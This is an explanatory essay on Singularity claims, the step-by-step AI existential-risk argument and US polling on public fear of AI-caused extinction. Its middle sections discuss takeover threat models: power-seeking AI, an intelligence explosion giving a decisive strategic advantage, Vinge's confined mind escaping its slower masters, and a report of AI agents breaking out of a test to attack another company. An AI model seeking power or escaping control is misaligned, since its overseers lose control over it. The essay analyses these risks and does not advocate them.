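# Public perception of Singularity claims, and how hype and pseudo-expertise affect the credibility of AI risk arguments

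## What Singularity claims are and how AI risk arguments grew out of them

The Singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence drives technical change faster than people can predict or control. Most writers on the subject expect it to come from a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human in nearly every field. *Hyper Intelligence*, a topic page from the engineers' association IEEE, explains that this definition excludes systems that beat people only at a limited set of tasks. For example, a chess program is not a superintelligence, even if it beats every human player.

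AI existential risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. The people who first warned of it shared much of their vocabulary and some of their reasoning with Singularity writers. The best known of those writers also promised an end to ageing and named the year. People who find these promises ridiculous may dismiss the warnings too. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much the warnings depend on the promises.

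### Three statements of the Singularity

The oldest of the three main statements is I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, imagined a machine that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Because designing machines is one of those tasks, he reasoned, the machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. He called this runaway cycle an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine before the end of the twentieth century. It would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

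Good's warning is in that proviso, but one online collection of his quotations ends the sentence just before it. Six years earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had written more bluntly that the explosion might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled it.

Good's reasoning covers only the step to one better machine, and whether an explosion follows depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, a layman's introduction from 2016, describes a case in which an AI system starts the year making a breakthrough every nine days, and each breakthrough speeds up its work by about a tenth. If each wait is a tenth shorter than the last, the waits run nine days, then 8.1, then 7.3, and however many there are, they add up to no more than ninety days. By the end of March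 the breakthroughs come every second. But if the gains halve each time, so that the first breakthrough adds a tenth to the system's speed, the second a twentieth and the third a fortieth, there is no explosion, and the system never becomes more than about 21 per cent faster than it was on January 1. Much of the technical dispute is about which case is closer to the truth. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) reviews the critics, listing doubts about growth first, and then possible bottlenecks in computing power, in physics and in what anyone can find out.

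In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that once greater-than-human intelligence arrived, "our models must be discarded", because minds beyond human understanding would be driving events. He thought science-fiction writers had felt this difficulty first, when their most careful extrapolations began to reach a limit. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he saw four ways it might come: a computer, a large network, a close link between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain. He considered human extinction one possible outcome. He also allowed that the Singularity might never happen, in which case hardware would stop improving early in the 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design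 work.

If nobody can model what a greater intelligence would do, as Vinge claimed, then strictly speaking nobody can be sure that it would kill everyone or that it would bring the benefits people promise. Vinge got around this by using analogies, mostly to how people treat animals, though an analogy is much weaker than a model.

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that machines would reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2020s and that the Singularity would come in 2045. The machine intelligence created in that year, he wrote, would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He based these dates on the exponential improvement of information technology, arguing that the overall trend is smooth enough to forecast even though no single project is. He compared the trend to a gas, whose pressure a physicist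 can calculate without following any one molecule. By his figures, the computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every year, so it grows about a thousandfold in ten years and a millionfold in twenty. Kurzweil kept the 2045 date in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, published in 2024.

Kurzweil's date for the Singularity does not clearly follow from the curves. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, could not see why the changes he expected in the mid-2040s would count as a profound disruption when those he expected in the early 2030s would not.

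Besides intelligent machines, Kurzweil's book promised that tiny robots in the blood would destroy disease and reverse ageing, and that people would merge with their technology. "Our mortality will be in our own hands", he wrote in the opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005). He did warn of engineered viruses and other dangers. But the AI risk argument is about a conflict between people and a superintelligence, which hardly arises if people themselves become the superintelligence.

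These are different claims, and they do not fit together very well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), argued in a 2007 essay for the institute that the modest versions support one another, while the strong versions tend to conflict. Extending Kurzweil's curves to 2099 requires assuming that greater-than-human minds will not change the pace of progress, which contradicts Good, and that people will still be able to forecast, which contradicts Vinge.

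Refuting one claim therefore does not refute the others. If chips stopped improving, Kurzweil's dates would be wrong, but Good's machine could still write better software for existing chips. If each improvement made the next one harder to find, Good's explosion would stall, but computing might still get cheaper for decades, and a mind somewhat above the human level would still be hard to predict. Vinge's strong claim is open to a separate objection. A weak chess player can predict that a strong program will win without being able to predict its moves, so some things about a greater intelligence may be predictable. This objection does not affect Good's or Kurzweil's claims.

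The public is not solely to blame for confusing the three meanings, since Kurzweil also combines them. In his account, machines redesign themselves in ever shorter cycles, which is Good's mechanism, and an "event horizon" hides what comes afterwards, which is Vinge's point. Yudkowsky complained of a fourth meaning that people pick up third-hand, which is that some nerds believe something enormous and unspecified is about to happen. This version is easy to ridicule because it offers no premises that critics could examine or refute.

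### The AI risk argument, step by step

The worry is older than the word "Singularity" in its present sense. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, goes back to 1951, when Turing said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the worry its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). In outline the argument has four steps:

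1. People could build a superintelligence. (No Singularity required.)
2. It may come soon. (A Singularity would make this likelier, but the step does not depend on one.)
3. Its goals may not be ours. (No Singularity required.)
4. People could not stop it. (Some versions depend on an intelligence explosion, others do not.)

The first step assumes that a machine could surpass human ability. *Insidious Imaginaries*, Dejan Grba's hostile survey of AI speculation (2025), objects that nobody knows whether computation can reproduce human intelligence, and that Bostrom treats the possibility as too obvious to need explaining. The objection is fair against anyone who claims certainty, but it has less force against a careful version of the argument that depends only on how well a machine performs. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith bases his argument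 on systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy, engineering and persuasion. Whether such systems would think like people or be conscious is a separate question.

The risk argument differs from Kurzweil's on timing. Carlsmith's main argument does not depend on anyone building the systems within a given period, and the Singularity Institute, despite its name, gave no date and expected the obstacle to be software rather than hardware. An intelligence explosion can still shorten the wait. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) thought human-level AI possible this century, with systems far beyond it following "fairly rapidly". How soon the systems arrive mostly affects how urgent the preparations are. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the field, goes further and finds the discussion justified even for someone who thinks the event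 very improbable, since so much is at stake. High stakes are a reason to study a danger but not evidence that it is likely, and advocates who treat them as such evidence are overstating their case.

The third step rests on what Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and morality vary independently, so a system could be extremely effective at reaching its goals without those goals being good. The Singularity Institute saw the danger as indifference rather than malice, because a machine might use the scarce resources people need to live for something else. Grba sees no reason why software built to pursue a fixed goal would conceive of domination and adopt it as its purpose, but the argument does not require this. In Carlsmith's version, a system seeks power because power helps with whatever else it is trying to do, and domination is a by-product. How often real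 training would produce such a system is an empirical question that the orthogonality thesis cannot settle, since it establishes only that bad goals are possible.

The Singularity matters most at the fourth step. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critic's reconstruction of Bostrom, sets out the version that depends on an intelligence explosion. It starts from Bostrom's model of how fast a system's intelligence *I* grows:

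rate of change in *I* = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. When the system does the work itself, optimization power rises with *I*. If recalcitrance stays low, each gain in intelligence speeds up the next, and the system gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let it determine humanity's future. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows at a steady rate, which rivals might match. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on an assumption about recalcitrance, and the critic devotes much of the paper to challenging it.

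Carlsmith puts less weight than earlier writers on sudden jumps in capability, self-improvement and a single actor coming to dominate the world. In his argument, as *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) summarizes it, some capable systems develop goals that conflict with human ones and seek power to achieve them. Across many systems, this adds up until humanity has permanently lost control. The argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion, but it still needs an explanation of why people would fail to notice and respond in time, which is harder to give without an explosion.

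Vinge doubted that locking the machine up would work for long. He asked his readers to imagine themselves confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. The *Superintelligence FAQ* adds that a machine sealed in a cave is useless until someone acts on its advice, and that if people manufacture a cancer drug it proposes, it has affected the outside world. Both points hold however quickly the machine got so far ahead, but speed does affect how much practice people have had by then. In the FAQ's slow scenario, people have fifty years to test and correct machines that have reached average human ability but that the cleverest people can still outthink, while in its fast scenario they have days or weeks. Refuting the fast scenario therefore weakens the fourth step considerably but does not remove it.

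Carlsmith assigns a probability to each premise. Because these probabilities are multiplied, a modest disagreement about each step can lead to a large disagreement about the conclusion. For illustration, if each of the four steps has a 50% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four are true is about 6%. If each has a 90% chance, the result is about 66%.

Presenting the argument as a chain can also mislead readers. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* cites several authors who think that readers wrongly take the risk argument for a single story in which everything must go wrong in order. They prefer a fault tree, the diagram engineers use to map the separate ways a plant can fail. If there were two independent ways of losing control, each with an even chance, the probability of losing control would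 be three in four. A critic who refutes the intelligence explosion therefore rules out one branch but still has to examine the others, and advocates still have to show how likely each branch is.

### Hype, pseudo-expertise and source credibility

Such claims now reach people who have never visited a specialist forum. In July 2026 Sam Altman, head of the AI company OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", but added that there would be no single tipping point. His view is closer to Kurzweil's than to Good's. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that the Singularity had begun that year. Over the same months, warnings of extinction reached front pages and legislatures.

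Hype means claims about a technology's power, speed or danger, whether promises or warnings, that go beyond the evidence offered for them. A hyped claim may still turn out to be true. Grba describes a technology industry that habitually overpromises, and finds "intellectual charlatanism" in much of the speculation around it. His paper is a critical overview, so it can show that suspicion of such claims exists and what it consists of, but not how many people share it.

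Pseudo-expertise is authority claimed or granted on a question without the knowledge or record to justify it. Readers can grant this authority to speakers who never claimed it. For example, the *Superintelligence FAQ* answers the complaint that AI risk sounds like science fiction by listing people who are worried about it: the astrophysicist Stephen Hawking, the businessmen Bill Gates and Elon Musk, and Stuart Russell, a computer science professor who works on AI. Only Russell has spent a career on the subject, but a hurried reader may give equal weight to all four opinions.

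Source credibility is the extent to which listeners believe a speaker is competent and honest. Listeners can doubt one quality without doubting the other. A missed forecast damages a speaker's reputation for competence, while a financial stake in the technology raises doubts about honesty, even if the speaker knows the subject thoroughly.

Opinion polls alone cannot show whether bad advocacy makes people discount good arguments, because AI and the news about it also change between polls. A better test would give the same argument to similar groups of people, let one group first hear an exaggerated forecast or a discredited speaker, and compare how the groups judge the argument. Even a clear difference would not prove that the listeners were wrong to discount the argument. Someone who cannot check its steps has little to go on except the person presenting them, so for that listener a poor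 record is real evidence. Discounting the argument is a mistake when the speaker's fault has no bearing on the step in question, as when Kurzweil's 2045 date for the Singularity makes someone dismiss the idea that a machine's goals might differ from ours.

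## What the public believes about superintelligence and extinction

In polls, most Americans express concern that AI could end human life, at least when a pollster puts the idea to them directly. In September 2026 the research firm Public First asked US adults, for the news outlet Politico, how great the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. About ten days later, in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

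These figures record agreement with an idea that the pollster raised. They don't show how probable people think extinction is, whether they think about it unprompted, how much it worries them compared with other problems, or whether it affects what they do.

### Why the percentages differ so much

Other pollsters have worded the question differently. YouGov (2025) asked Americans how concerned they were about extinction, while Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked how likely it was. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll in which the American magazine The Argument also asked registered voters about likelihood. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* gives the sample size and interview dates for the Quinnipiac poll.

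| Dates | Sample | View that respondents expressed | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | Very or somewhat concerned about AI causing the end of the human race | 43% | YouGov |
| 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | Very or somewhat likely that "AI will destroy humanity" at some point | 53% | Yahoo/YouGov |
| 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI | 27% | Jain |
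| 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | The Blaze |
| 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University |

These shares cannot be read as a trend, because the questions, the answer options and the groups surveyed all changed from one poll to the next. Plotted on a graph, they would appear to show public alarm rising in 2025, falling by half the following spring and rising sharply in September.

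In *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter who considers YouGov reputable points out that the word "concerned" makes its question ambiguous. Respondents may think they are being asked how worried they are, given how probable they think extinction is, or how bad extinction would be. On the second reading, almost anyone could truthfully answer "very concerned", including someone who puts the chance at one in a million. Quinnipiac's question is even easier to agree with because it says "could potentially".

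Politico's options avoid the word but leave "moderate" and "significant" undefined. A person who gave AI a 2% chance of destroying humanity might reasonably call that a moderate risk, since few people would board a plane with those odds of crashing. Politico wrote that 63% "say AI could destroy humanity one day", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. That is a fair summary, but about two-fifths of those people had chosen "moderate".

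In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, respondents judged five predictions about AI, one after another, with no "not sure" option. Majorities called every one of them likely:

- 64% thought AI would be able to perform any intellectual task a human can.
- 63% thought it would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it.
- 61% thought it would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence.
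- 60% thought it would help solve problems such as cancer and climate change.
- 53% thought it would destroy humanity.

At least 24% of respondents must have said it was likely both that AI will never surpass human intelligence and that it will become too intellectually advanced to control, because the shares who agreed with each statement, 61% and 63%, add up to 124%. Some of them may have had a consistent view, such as expecting a system that is less intelligent than people overall but too fast to stop. Others were probably agreeing with whatever sounded plausible, which would also explain why such similar majorities agreed with hopeful and frightening predictions.

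An earlier question in the same survey gives more reason for caution. YouGov asked what effect AI would have on humanity as a whole, and 47% said mostly negative, 29% said equally positive and negative, 10% said mostly positive and 13% were not sure. At least roughly 6% of respondents therefore thought AI was likely to destroy humanity but did not expect its effect on humanity to be mostly negative. The simplest explanation is that people with no settled view could say so on the earlier question but had to pick a side on the other.

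In a separate survey about technology in general, YouGov found 41% of Americans concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, about the same share as for AI alone. Logically, the broader worry should be at least as common, since it also covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. The surveys took place at different times, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that many people who answer such questions are expressing a general unease about where technology is going.

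The answers still have some value, since even the lowest figure, 27%, is far higher than we would expect if most people found the idea too silly to consider. But the gap between 27% and 73% is too wide for anyone to quote one number as the share of Americans who fear extinction.

### How likely, how important, and what people do

The word "likely" is the closest these polls come to a probability, and the share choosing a "likely" answer was 27% in The Argument's poll and 53% in Yahoo/YouGov's. The Argument polled registered voters rather than all adults, which may explain part of the difference. Yahoo/YouGov also set no deadline, and 34% of its respondents chose "somewhat likely", an easy answer for people who had never thought about the question and had no way to say so. The strongest answers were closer. In October 2025, 20% called the destruction of humanity "very likely", and in September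 2026, 17% called it almost certain. A cautious guess is that about a fifth of American adults hold this view with some conviction, and that a larger group will agree with it when asked.

Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic who warned publicly of extinction in September 2026, put the chance of it happening within the next decade at more than 10%. People who answered "almost certain" made a stronger claim than he did, although Politico's question did not specify a time frame.

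Few Americans treat the danger as a priority. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues, and 25% of all voters called extinction possible or likely without ranking AI that high. If 27% called extinction possible or likely overall, then about 2% did so and also ranked AI as a top issue. That is roughly one in fourteen of that group, hardly more than the share among voters in general. Rounding makes the calculation imprecise, but believing that AI could end the human race seems to do very little to make AI a political priority.

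Results are similar when people have to think of an issue themselves. In June 2026, RMG Research asked 2,000 registered voters to describe the most important political issue in a few words. In the results published by Napolitan News Service (2026), the economy was far ahead of everything else. AI did not have its own category, though climate had one with 1%. Some answers about AI may have gone into "other", which held 6%, or into the economy if people mentioned jobs. The survey came before that summer's AI security incidents and the September warnings, so the ranking may have changed since.

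Rankings depend on which options the pollster offers. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against building superhuman AI, asked people to rate reasons for not developing advanced AI, and the highest-rated reasons concerned human extinction, human enfeeblement and the concentration of power. People who rate these reasons highly on a list may never raise them unprompted. When YouGov asked in 2023 about several possible causes of human extinction, at least four worried more people than AI did.

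Jain thinks the gap between belief and priority exists because a danger stays theoretical until people notice its effects in their own lives, after which opinion can change quickly. He compares it with abortion, where polls before the end of Roe v. Wade did little to predict how badly the ruling would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections. That is plausible, but people may also see no way to act. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), brought up the film *Terminator* himself, yet his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and he added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". One interview cannot show how common this feeling is. Or perhaps many of the people who answer "likely" don't believe it very firmly, in which case their low ranking of the issue needs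 no special explanation.

There is less evidence about behaviour than about opinion. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 58% of adults had used an AI chatbot and 85% of those users had found chatbots helpful, so at least a tenth of all respondents both used the technology and thought AI likely to destroy humanity. People can fear extinction and still use chatbots without hypocrisy, since one person giving them up would make no difference to the danger.

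People resist AI by opposing data centres, the buildings full of computers that run it. Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*, reports that 65% of Americans opposed having one in their own community, and that communities across the country had protested. Opponents' main reasons were electricity costs, water use and noise. These complaints are not about superintelligence, so the opposition gives advocates little evidence of public alarm about it.

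Support for slowing AI down is much broader than any sign of action, though its size again depends on the options:

- Quinnipiac offered four positions on the pace of development. 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.
- Reuters/Ipsos, whose poll of 1,277 adults The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports, found 55% who thought a slowdown would be a good thing and 13% who thought it would be bad.
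- Politico found 48% for pausing development and 31% for continuing it.
- The AP-NORC Center, in the poll that the Los Angeles Times describes, found 64% who thought AI was developing too fast and 8% who thought it too slow.

In every case more people favoured caution than speed. But someone could exaggerate the support for stopping AI by merging Quinnipiac's two groups to get 77%, or play it down by quoting 30%. Respondents also give up nothing by agreeing to a slowdown. Quinnipiac came closest to stating a trade-off when it asked about requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% still said yes. But people who already think AI is moving too fast would see slower development as a benefit.

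### What changed, and what the warnings of September did not move

Measuring a change in opinion requires the same pollster to ask similar samples the same question. YouGov has repeated its question about "the end of the human race" for several years. In 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. That share fell to 36% in a November and December 2024 survey reported by MarketingProfs, then rose to 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June.

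Whether such changes are real depends on the margin of error, the range within which chance alone could move a result. For a difference between two independent polls, the margin is larger than for either poll:

margin of the difference = √(first margin² + second margin²)

The June 2025 survey had a margin of error of about 4 points. If March's was similar, the margin for the difference is about 5.7 points, so the 6-point rise is barely outside it. The fall from 46% to 36% is much less likely to be due to chance, because the 2023 sample was so large. The setting did change slightly, since the 2023 question came last in a three-question poll and earlier questions can influence answers. With that reservation, concern about extinction fell while AI systems became steadily more capable.

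In April 2025, Quinnipiac University (2025) found that 44% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 38% thought the opposite. By March 2026, the figures were 55% and 34% (Quinnipiac University, 2026). That summer, AI agents broke out of a test and attacked another company. In September, industry insiders warned of extinction and the heads of leading companies called for a slower pace. When Quinnipiac asked again at the end of that month, the figures were 53% and 34%. The March and September polls had margins of error of 3.3 and 3.5 points, so a difference of less than about 4.8 points between them could be chance, and the 2-point fall is too small to show that opinion changed.

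The warnings may still have had an effect. A warning about human extinction is unlikely to change people's views of what AI does for them day to day, so Quinnipiac's question about human survival would be a better test. Without an earlier result for comparison, however, the 73% cannot show whether concern rose. The repeated question does suggest that the largest recent shift in everyday attitudes came before the September warnings, during a year when people were also worrying about jobs. Birnbaum reports that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose by 14 points to 70% between April 2025 and March 2026.

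Reuters/Ipsos instead asked several times in 2026 whether AI was having a negative effect on society. The share who said it was rose from 36% in August to 39% on 20 September, the highest since the series began in March. With a margin of error of 3 points, that increase is also too small to distinguish from chance. Most respondents (69%) said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown.

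### Whom people fear and whom they trust

Most Americans worry more about people using AI to cause harm than about AI systems pursuing their own goals, which is the subject of the AI risk argument. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing it. In a September poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried about people misusing them.

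A respondent who pictures a dictator with AI-designed weapons can agree that AI threatens human survival without accepting, or ever having heard, that a machine's goals might conflict with ours. The Yahoo/YouGov figures are consistent with this, since at least 14% of respondents thought it likely both that AI would destroy humanity and that it would never surpass human intelligence. Wide agreement in polls that AI threatens our survival is therefore weak evidence of whether people accept the reasoning behind that claim. Advocates can't assume that people who share their fear will support the same policies, since measures to keep AI out of the wrong hands might do nothing about a system that nobody controls.

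Democrats and Republicans differ less on whether AI is a danger than on how serious the danger is. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reports that in August 2023, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans told YouGov that AI could someday threaten humanity's existence. In Politico's poll three years later, 17% of voters on both the left and the right thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but 26% on the left saw a significant risk, compared with 17% on the right. The gap was wider in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. This could be the start of a partisan divide, especially as President Trump opposes slowing AI down. The wording of the questions could also explain it, since almost anyone can accept that AI "could someday" threaten humanity, while calling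 the risks "very serious" implies that the government should act.

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. Quinnipiac found that 45% had no trust in them at all, 29% had "not so much", and only 3% had a lot. Reuters/Ipsos found that 73% worried the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society.

Despite this low trust, many people think the companies' warnings are sincere. According to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, a Turkish report on the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought AI executives sincerely believed their warnings that the technology could destroy humanity, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing meant to make the products seem more powerful or important. If both polls are accurate, many Americans distrust these executives but still think they mean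 what they say about the danger. These views are consistent, because someone can believe that a company director is honestly frightened and still doubt that he will put public safety ahead of his business. A single question about "trust" combines the two judgments, so the 74% does not measure how many people disbelieve the warnings.

### How the public compares with experts

AI experts are much more optimistic than the public about AI's effects. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared a sample of US adults with about a thousand American AI experts, whom it found through AI conference programmes. It reported that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey found similar public views about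 the next ten years, with 18% expecting a positive effect, 42% a negative one and 32% an equal mixture.

These questions are about the overall effect on the country, so they don't show that experts consider extinction impossible. An expert might expect great benefits and still see a small chance of catastrophe, as many AI researchers do when surveyed about it directly. Experts' optimism may reflect their knowledge, but people who choose to work on a technology are also likely to have thought well of it beforehand, and many earn their living from it. Comparing percentages cannot separate these explanations.

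The public's fear of extinction does not seem to come mainly from ignorance, because the little evidence available suggests that it is no weaker among people who know more about AI. In YouGov's survey of late 2024, MarketingProfs reports, 36% of all respondents were concerned that AI might end the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. In the YouGov survey about technology in general, 43% of people who had worked in the technology industry were concerned, compared with 41% of everyone else. More of the technology workers also said they were not concerned, because fewer were undecided. Both measures of knowledge are imperfect, since people may misjudge how much they know and a job in the technology industry may have nothing to do with AI. Regular users were more hopeful about AI's effect on society. In June 2025, 51% of those who used AI tools at least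 weekly expected it to be positive, compared with 26% of Americans overall.

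## Why claims about superintelligence strike people as absurd

Many Americans agree when a pollster suggests that AI could end human life, but people who argue against the idea often call it ridiculous rather than wrong. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) collects some of their phrases, including "Terminator-like fantasies", "nerd Apocalypse" and "so ludicrous that it defies logic". Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks the danger is real, attributes some of this to optimism, since people tend to think misfortune is less likely to happen to them than to others. He also suspects that pride plays a part, because a superior machine would threaten people's sense of their own worth. He has no experimental evidence for either explanation.

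Psychologists have shown that people misjudge risks in systematic ways, and writers on AI often borrow these results to explain why claims about superintelligence seem absurd. But most of the experiments were about things like floods, birds and insurance. They can show how such a reaction might arise, but not why a particular person rejects the AI risk argument or whether the argument is sound.

### Strangeness and film images

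The absurdity heuristic is the habit of judging a claim false because it sounds strange, without examining the argument for it. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that gives quick and usually adequate answers. Someone using this one compares the claimed event with things that ordinarily happen and judges it improbable if it looks nothing like them.

Usually this works well. Someone who hears that a dead man has walked out of a cemetery doesn't need to look into the details. But the blogger Scott Alexander, in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, gives the example of a man who hears about evolution and finds it too absurd to think about, because monkeys obviously can't turn into humans. Alexander quotes Yudkowsky, who described three situations in which the shortcut fails:

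- A known law contradicts appearances. A helium balloon rises, which looks wrong to anyone who has only seen things fall, but physics predicts it. Yudkowsky's historical case is the radio pioneer Lee de Forest, who faced a fraud accusation in 1913 for saying that it would be possible before long to send the human voice across the Atlantic.
- Good statistical evidence points to an odd conclusion, and people ignore the evidence because of the conclusion.
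- The forecast reaches so far ahead that ordinary life will have changed. Yudkowsky thought that fifty years was usually enough for that.

Forecasts of superintelligence belong mainly to the third group. Yudkowsky went further and claimed that over the last few centuries people would have predicted the future better by saying "I don't know" than by ruling out whatever sounded absurd. That is probably too strong, because people remember the strange predictions that came true, and he did not try to count those that did not.

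Neither writer tested the shortcut on claims about AI. A test would have to vary how strange the same claim sounds while keeping the evidence for it constant. The closest data come from Kestin and Soares (2026). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of 89 people at Harvard before and after a talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argued that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction. If the claim sounds absurd at first hearing, people who had heard little about it should have given lower estimates of the risk before the talk than the others did. But those estimates showed no significant link with how much people had already heard, and the median was about 50%. The respondents had, however, chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and people who found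 the idea laughable had probably stayed away.

Films may affect the reaction too. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) complained that journalists cite the *Terminator* films as though they were documentaries. He thought people half-remember a film as something that has already happened and so could happen again, which he called generalising from fictional evidence. The idea combines two experimental findings, availability and anchoring. Availability means that people judge an event more common when examples come to mind easily. Anchoring means that a number people have just seen influences their estimates. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it with a wheel of fortune that stopped at either 15 or 65, after which subjects estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate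 was 25 among those who had seen 15 and 45 among those who had seen 65, although the number had appeared to be random.

Yudkowsky reasoned that if a random number can do this, a whole film should do more. He may be right, but a film isn't a number on the same scale as the answer, and he had no measurement of its effect. It is also unclear whether films make people take the danger more or less seriously. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of speakers' reasoning about AI risk, includes the argument that a century of robot stories has made a takeover look like the logical next step. The critics Yampolskiy quotes mention the same films to dismiss the danger.

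Films may also leave people with the wrong version of the claim. The Terminator has a body and sets out to kill. Two of the common objections to AI risk that Yampolskiy lists are that AI can't be conscious and that it can't hurt anyone without a body. Both are reasonable replies to the film, but Carlsmith's argument doesn't require AI to be conscious or have a body.

### Growth that is faster than it looks

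Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate a quantity that keeps multiplying by the same factor. Experiments have firmly established the bias using numbers and graphs, but they did not test it on AI. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the start of an exponentially growing series and asked them to continue it by intuition. Nine out of ten gave less than half the correct figure.

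Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, illustrate the difficulty with an index that stands at 3 in 1971 and then rises to 7, 20, 55 and, in 1975, 148. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before. They report that most people, when they see such numbers, extrapolate as if they were using only about a fifth of the exponent. For 1980 that gives:

correct value: 148 × e^5 ≈ 22,000

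typical guess: 148 × e^(0.2 × 5) ≈ 400

The second line is only a rough guide because it leaves out a factor in their model that varied from person to person. Still, someone who added the last yearly increase, 93, five more times would get 613, which is closer to the truth than 400.

People do even worse with graphs and better with some other presentations. When Timmers and Wagenaar gave Dutch students shrinking series instead of growing ones, about a quarter of them extrapolated correctly. The people tested in *Intuition and exponential growth* were highly educated and knew about the bias, but still badly misjudged how much a slower growth rate would change the result. They did somewhat better when the experimenters stated growth as a doubling time. According to *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, people are also overconfident in these guesses.

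*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) applies this to AI and suggests that society may be underestimating how fast change will come. It cites a trend in which AI capabilities double every seven months, which would make the systems of 2030 about 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, though it notes that the trend may not hold for real-world tasks. The public seems to expect less from AI than specialists do. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), experts rated most of the AI developments they were shown as more likely than the public did. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes forecasting contests in which specialists also underestimated AI's progress on standard tests. Either growth bias or ordinary caution could explain both results.

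The bias also doesn't show whether a curve will continue. A person who guesses low may misjudge compounding, or may have noticed that real growth usually slows down, as an epidemic does when it runs out of people to infect. And because the bias only concerns pace, it could lead someone to think that superintelligence is a century away, but it doesn't explain why they would find it silly to call such a machine dangerous.

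### Distance, large numbers and the lack of a precedent

People can accept that a danger is real and still feel that it has nothing to do with them. Psychologists use the term "psychological distance" for how remote an event feels in time, space, social connection or likelihood. People tend to think of remote events abstractly and feel little personal concern about them.

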